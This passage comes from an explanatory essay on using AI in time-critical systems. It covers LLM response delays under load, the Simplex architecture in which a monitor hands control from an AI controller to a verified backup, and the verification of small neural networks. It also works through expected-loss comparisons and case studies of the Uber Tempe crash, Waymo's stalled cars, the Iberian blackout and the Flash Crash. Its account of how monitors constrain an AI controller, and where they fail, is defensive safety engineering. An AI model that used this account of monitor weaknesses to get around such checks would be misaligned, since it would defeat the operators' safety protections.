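where *t₀* is the time until the first token appears and *r* is the number of tokens per second after that. With 8 requests, *t₀* was about 2 seconds, which left room for some 1,500 tokens. With 56, it was about 10 seconds, which left room for about 600, while a typical thinking answer needed 1,260. The fast answers had only seven tokens, so they all arrived in time.

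The experiment used one model and one GPU, and the researchers created the bursts deliberately. In an earlier trial, 56 simulated laboratories sending ordinary requests with thinking turned off did not fully load the same GPU. A server at a grid or plant could likewise keep up with requests for years.

An emergency may create such a burst, because one fault can prompt many systems to request help at once. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, many Waymo cars did this, although they sent their requests to people, not an LLM. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500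 cars stalled, and Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Owners should therefore measure response times at the load they expect in an emergency. They can also reserve capacity for urgent requests or require short answers. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can operate more independently.

### The Simplex architecture

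Engineers can also accept that the AI will sometimes fail and limit the consequences. The best-known way to do this is the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance that was already 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) appeared. It has four parts:

- **Complex controller:** This part normally runs the system. It may contain AI, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
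- **Backup controller:** A simpler, verified controller can keep the system safe, though perhaps less efficiently.
- **Monitor:** This part tracks the state of the system and the complex controller's commands.
- **Switching rule:** The rule determines when the backup takes over and when the complex controller may resume.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor can let the learner make mistakes but has to step in while there is still room to stop.

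The switching rule depends on the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains a common way to design the rule. Engineers shrink the set by the furthest the system could move before the next check, and the backup takes over as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If *v* is the speed, *a* the braking rate and *t* the delay before the brakes act, the backup has to take over at a distance of at least

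*v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)*

Braking alone takes 20² ÷ 12 = 33.3 metres. If monitoring and actuation take 0.4 seconds, the vehicle covers another 8 metres, so the switch must come 41.3 metres before the obstacle. This assumes a steady speed during the delay. If the AI could be accelerating at 3 metres per second squared in that time, the total would rise to 45.7 metres.

If the vehicle instead waited 3 seconds for an AI's answer, it would need 93.3 metres to stop. With a sensor that detects obstacles 60 metres away, it would have to slow to about 14 metres a second. With Simplex, the monitor never waits for the AI, so a late answer does not affect the stopping distance.

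The monitor and the backup still need a known worst-case response time, but they can be short, conventional programs.

### Proofs about small networks

Engineers can prove how some small neural networks will behave. Early work used networks that compress the large tables of advice in ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that a program could check such a network against exact safety properties, such as never reporting "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

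A proof of this kind covers every input within a range, which no number of tests can do. Suppose a neuron calculates 2*x* − *y* and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If *x* lies between 1 and 2 and *y* between 0 and 1, the output must lie between 1 and 4. A verifier calculates such ranges layer by layer until it reaches the network's output. If the final range is too wide for a proof, the verifier splits the input ranges into smaller ones and tries again.

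The standard test has 45 networks of 300 neurons each and 186 questions, each asking whether a network satisfies a given property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools answered all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases, and the tools found an input that violated it in the other 47. Before a network is installed, finding a violation is as useful to an engineer as confirming that the property holds.

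Larger networks are still difficult to verify. The best tool settled 160 of 200 questions about one group of image classifiers, and 38 of 60 in a set that deliberately included very hard cases. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network. The LLM in the server experiment has about 8 billion parameters, and it would also be hard to define "good advice" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

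The verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to support a claimed violation, and the overall winner did so once. Some tools now produce a proof that a separate program can check, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) left out competition problems that were too large for its proof-producing tool. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a real computer rounds its calculations, which may change a borderline result.

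A network can also satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in situations the properties do not cover. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) address this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* by comparing a network with the original table at every entry. Their networks reproduce at least 97 per cent of the entries, and a small extra table stores the correct answers for the rest. The combination matches the original table exactly and, for horizontal manoeuvres, uses almost a thousand times less memory.

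The comparison covers only the points in the table, so it does not show what the network does between them. It also would not reveal a mistake in the original table. Christensen and colleagues used simplified systems, and the tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger.

Finally, a proof about one answer does not show that a long series of answers keeps the system safe. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated drug delivery, describes earlier work on collision avoidance that combines two proofs to show this. In the braking example, engineers would first prove from the physics that a vehicle always stops in time if it brakes whenever the obstacle is within the switching distance. They would then prove that the network always brakes in that situation. Together, the proofs would show that the vehicle stops in time throughout the journey, provided the sensors and brakes work as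 assumed.

### Limits of monitors and backups

Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no simple safe backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) partly address this problem in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, with a design whose backup doesn't have to be proven safe in advance. Before each command, a monitor checks whether the system could carry it out and then follow a safe plan. If so, the monitor allows the command and stores the plan; otherwise, the system follows the last stored plan.

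This method prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. It needs an accurate model of how the system moves and a safe plan to begin with. Once voltage is rising out of control on a grid, there may be no safe plan to store, so operators would have to restrict the AI much earlier.

A monitor and an AI that share a sensor or a computer may fail together. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An operating-system fault that crashes the monitor or the backup removes that protection.

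Designers can give the monitor its own sensor and computer, but separate equipment is not always independent. Suppose two sensors each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same obstacle 1 time in 1,000,000. If fog also blinded both sensors to 1 obstacle in 10,000, they would both miss an obstacle about 100 times as often. The designers would have to choose sensors that fail in different conditions, such as a camera and a radar.

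The third objection is that a cautious switching rule can lose the benefit of the AI. On a wet road, the vehicle might brake at only 3 metres per second squared, so the monitor would have to take over at 74.7 metres. A monitor that always assumed a wet road would also take over at that distance on a dry one, where 41.3 metres is enough. In dense traffic, the AI might then hardly ever be in control.

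*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same problem in rules that engineers calculate in advance, which are quick to apply but can be too restrictive. Designers can provide several backups or adapt the rule to current conditions. For example, the vehicle could measure the road's grip and use the shorter distance when the road is dry. But the measurement then becomes part of the safety function, and an error that makes a wet road seem dry would delay the switch by 33 metres.

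## When does waiting cause harm, and when does it protect?

A backup controller's usefulness depends on the state it can bring the system to. If that state is safe and quick to reach, a late answer from an AI may do no harm beyond lost production. Without such a state, every second of waiting can make the outcome worse.

### Stopping, holding and carrying on

Systems differ in what they can do while they wait for an answer.

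- **Stopping is safe:** A conveyor belt in a factory can stop within seconds and stay stopped. Waiting costs output but injures nobody.
- **Holding is safe for a while:** A town can draw water from its reservoir for some hours with the pumps off. Waiting is harmless until the reservoir runs low.
- **No safe state is close:** An aircraft in flight needs a fallback action that keeps it flying until it reaches a runway.

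Shutting down an electricity grid is itself a disaster, even though protection systems disconnect equipment before it burns out. After the Iberian blackout, restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. For decisions about a whole grid, it makes more sense to assume that no safe state is close.

Whether waiting causes harm can also depend on the surroundings. A car can stop safely on an empty street, but stopping on a freeway or in front of an ambulance creates a new danger.

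### Comparing the expected losses

A designer can compare the average loss from acting at once with the average loss from waiting for an AI. With invented numbers, let an immediate fallback action cost 10. The AI answers in time in 70 per cent of cases, at an average cost of 4. In the other 30 per cent, the fallback comes late and costs 25. Using the AI then costs

*0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 25 = 10.3*

This is more than 10, so the designer should exclude the AI. If the AI answered in time in 80 per cent of cases, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 25 = 8.2, so the designer should use it.

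More generally, let *F* be the cost of an immediate fallback, *L* the cost of a late one, *A* the average cost when the AI answers in time, and *p* the share of cases in which it does. If a late fallback costs more than a timely answer, the AI is worth using when

*p > (L − F) ÷ (L − A)*

In the example, the AI has to be on time in at least 15 ÷ 21, or about 71 per cent, of cases. This figure depends heavily on how much harm a late fallback causes.

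| Cost of a late fallback | Share of answers that must be on time |
|---|---|
| 10 (waiting does no harm) | Any share |
| 15 | 45% |
| 25 | 71% |
| 100 | 94% |

The same AI can therefore be suitable for a system that can hold its state but not for one that can't, even if its speed and accuracy are the same in both. Where a late fallback could kill someone, owners would also need a limit on how often the fallback may be late.

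The cost of 4 must come from the answers that arrive on time. Late answers may be more valuable than on-time ones, so designers have to score each answer for both value and timeliness.

Designers can sometimes choose a third option: start the fallback at once and cancel it if the AI's answer arrives in time. If starting and cancelling adds 1 to the loss for each on-time answer, the average loss in the original example falls to 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5, lower than with either alternative. This works only if cancelling the fallback does little harm. It could suit a car, which can release its brakes after half a second, but not an interceptor missile that could hit the wrong aircraft before the AI's answer arrives.

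### One second without braking

In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself at night through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had programmed the car to suppress hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator in the driver's seat could take over. Uber told investigators that it had feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently.

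The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards its record of her movement at each change |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision, and the one-second suppression begins |
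| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at about 63 km/h |

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from impact when its software detected the emergency, and that it covered 19 of those metres during the suppression. Braking at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared over all 22 metres would have cut the car's speed from about 70 km/h to about 28. Braking that hard over the 3.6 metres left after the suppression would have cut it only from 65 to 60. These figures assume that the brakes reach full force instantly, but Uber's software limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the benefit of acting at once would have been smaller.

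The car did not brake hard even after the one-second suppression ended. Uber had programmed it to use maximum braking only if that would prevent a crash, not if it would just make one less severe. The NTSB concluded that this rule made the tests more dangerous. It thought the suppression might be technically reasonable in an experimental system that makes many errors, but criticised its combination with the braking rule.

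Other delays mattered more than the one-second wait. The software took 4.4 seconds after first detecting the woman to recognise the emergency. The operator was looking down at her phone, where she was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other.

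Still, the suppression shows how a pause can fail. The car kept moving towards the woman, and the operator received no alert when the one-second pause began, so she did not know that she needed to intervene. Even an alert might not have been enough, since drivers need about 3 seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of the road. Uber later phased out the suppression and let its cars brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

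### Cars waiting at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped to wait for remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Waymo says it introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they worked during smaller outages.

A check that works for a few cars can fail suddenly as demand grows. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 15 arrive, most cars get a quick reply. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. These numbers are also invented, because Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long its cars waited.

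Waymo's account is plausible but incomplete. It attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and accepts that slow replies added to congestion "in some cases". With more than 1,500 cars stalled, the problem was probably larger than "some cases" suggests. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo mentions only the backlog of requests, but the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If some cars could not reach the staff at all, hiring more staff would not have helped them.

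If each request had had a time limit, a car that received no reply could have treated the dark signal as a four-way stop. This carries some risk, since a car presumably requests help at the junctions where it is least certain. A car that is too uncertain to cross could pull over instead, which is closer to a safe state than stopping in a traffic lane. Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

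An earthquake would be a harder test for robotaxis than the San Francisco outage, because it could cut power and communications while many people needed ambulances. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said regulators should require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

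### Minutes to deliberate, then seconds

Grid operators had time to deliberate before the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. After midday, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records a local oscillation of 0.63 hertz, or one swing every 1.6 seconds, and a wider one of 0.21 hertz, or one every 4.8 seconds. Operators could not react to each swing, but the oscillations lasted long enough for them to respond to the overall pattern.

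The Spanish and French operators followed a procedure they had agreed in advance. They connected more lines, reduced the flow between the two countries and set a direct-current link between them to carry a fixed amount of power. Red Eléctrica (2025) describes the fixed-power setting as highly effective, and ENTSO-E's expert panel confirms that the measures damped the oscillations.

The measures also raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range at first. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists the lighter load that the measures left on the lines among the factors behind the collapse. The operators had enough time to solve the first problem, but their solution reduced their margin for the second. A slow AI adviser might have helped at this stage, for example by simulating how each measure would affect voltage, but the investigators did not test that idea.

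The final cascade left no time for such advice. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost another 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and one second later another 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Voltage was zero at 12:33:30, according to the Spanish government inquiry's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025).

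The 19 seconds after the first loss were the longest gap in the sequence. GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response in the video-game tests, would have answered just as the second group of generators tripped, leaving no time to check its advice. A conventional automatic switch could have acted within the gap, but EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that Spain made little use of such switches for its voltage-control devices.

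A late fallback would probably have done little more harm than an immediate one during the oscillations, but during the cascade it could have led to the loss of the whole grid. The same AI adviser could therefore be worth consulting at 12:20 and worth excluding at 12:33. Because deciding whether to keep listening to the adviser also takes time, operators would have to choose in advance when to stop, for example at the first loss of a large generator through high voltage.

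### Five seconds in a falling market

Waiting seems to have helped during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. It began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, describes how buy orders fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 pm and about 1,000 some four minutes later. A large investor was selling 75,000 contracts through an automated program, and the price fell by 5 per cent in five minutes.

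At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. Buyers returned, and the price recovered its losses over about ten minutes.

CME Group (2010) credits the pause with starting the recovery. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, an official panel of outside experts, agreed that the pause had worked (*Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities*, 2011). Still, a single event cannot show what would have happened without the pause. The market also remained fragile. FIA, the futures industry's association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of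 waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

Five seconds was enough because computers placed the new orders. The committee doubted that it would have been enough if alarming news had caused the fall. Many firms' trading programs had shut down that afternoon until senior staff could review them, which takes longer than five seconds. The committee recommended considering a longer second pause if the first attracted no buyers.

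Longer pauses can also cause harm. After the crash, exchanges introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares. The committee found that these kept trading closed even after buyers had returned, and that a single mistaken trade could trigger one. It preferred to first limit prices to a set range, within which trading could continue, and to pause only if buyers stayed away. It also suggested cutting the first market-wide halt from up to an hour to as little as ten minutes, because a long closure might add to the uncertainty.

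### Safe for one part, dangerous for the whole

While the E-Mini recovered, hundreds of individual shares and funds fell to absurd prices, some to a penny or less. Procter & Gamble lost 36 per cent at its lowest point. Berman, who worked on the investigation at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which began at different times. Each firm protected itself by withdrawing until it understood what was happening, but the market kept running without those firms, so the remaining sellers found even fewer buyers.

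San Francisco's stalled robotaxis had a similar effect on one another. Each one was probably safer standing still than crossing a junction it could not interpret, but together they blocked the streets. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

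In Spain, generators disconnected to avoid damage from high voltage. Some of them had been helping to limit the voltage, so losing them pushed it higher for the rest. A fallback that is safe for one machine can endanger the system if many machines use it at once, so designers have to test it at that scale.

A pause protects people if the dangerous process stops too, or if others can use the time to reduce the danger faster than it grows.

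| Pause | Did the dangerous process stop? | Could others use the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's one-second suppression | No, the car kept moving | Hardly, because the operator received no alert |
| Waymo's requests for confirmation | No, traffic built up behind the cars | Only to a limited extent, because requests piled up |
| Trading firms' separate pauses | No, other firms kept selling | Each firm could check its own data, but this brought no buyers |
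| CME's five-second pause | Yes, for that contract | Yes, buyers could enter orders |

CME's pause met both conditions, so it is a poor comparison for an AI that delays a decision while a plant keeps running. It is closer to an AI that works out its next step after a conventional trip has shut off the heat. If the process cannot stop, the pause has to give somebody a realistic chance to act, with an alert and enough time to respond.

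### Deadlines set by physics and deadlines set by people

Some deadlines exist only because an organisation has chosen to work quickly. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes an inherent shortage of time from an induced one and gives a military example of each.

A nuclear missile usually reaches its target less than 30 minutes after launch. Supporters of AI hope that it could detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would gain much. Even if a system is accurate on average, leaders cannot infer from that whether a particular alarm is real. The AI may also make mistakes that a person would not, and its reasons may be hard to understand. Because the stakes are so high, leaders would have to verify the alarm, which could use up the time gained. If the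 AI raised the alarm 3 minutes sooner but added 5 minutes of checking, leaders would have 2 minutes less to decide than they would without it.

The argument is sound as a warning, but it depends on how long the checks would take, which Amoroso and colleagues do not measure. Leaders also have to verify alarms from conventional systems, so only the extra checking time counts against using AI.

Their example of an induced shortage, Israel's reported use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza, rests on anonymous sources who spoke to the magazines +972 and Local Call. The sources said that automation raised output "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The system reportedly made errors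 in about 10 per cent of cases.

At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could get through 100 targets in about 33 minutes. Over an eight-hour day, the same reviewer could spend nearly 5 minutes on each target, and ten reviewers sharing the targets could spend 48 minutes on each. The figures come from separate press reports and may not describe the same work. If they are roughly right, the reviews were rushed because of how commanders organised them, not because of a physical limit.

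One way to tell whether a deadline is inherent is to consider what would happen if everyone involved agreed to wait. A missile in flight would still arrive, but most targets on a list would still be there the next day. Some targets move, so a military deadline can be partly inherent, but that is a reason to hurry only with those targets.

Many deadlines in civilian systems also depend on both physics and human choices. A car's braking distance depends on its speed, which people choose. Again assuming instant braking, Uber's car could have delayed braking for the full second and still stopped within the same 22 metres if it had been travelling at about 43 km/h or less.

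Where people choose the pace, slowing down is an alternative to both using AI and excluding it. Running the distillation column with less heat, for example, might slow the rise in pressure enough to give an operator the recommended 20 minutes. The operator could then respond without AI, or use a slow AI adviser and have time to check its advice. In military decisions, Amoroso and colleagues want designers to slow the process at the points where a judgement has the most serious consequences.

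Slower operation can also change the result of the loss comparison. In the invented example, using the AI that was on time in 70 per cent of cases led to an average loss of 10.3. If a slower pace reduced the loss from a late fallback from 25 to 12, that average would fall to 6.4. With the loss from an immediate fallback still at 10, slowing down to use the AI would be worthwhile if it added less than 3.6 in losses per emergency. That may be hard to achieve, because a plant loses output every day that it runs slowly, while emergencies are rare.

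Slowing down is hardest when an opponent or competitor sets the pace. An army that takes longer over each decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a trading firm that pauses alone may miss a sale. CME avoided this problem by stopping every trader in the contract at the same moment. Armed forces have no exchange to do this for them. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want a treaty to protect human control over AI advice, but they accept that relations between the major powers make one unlikely soon. Failing that, they want each country to write the same safeguards into its own military manuals, which would leave it exposed to rivals that did not.
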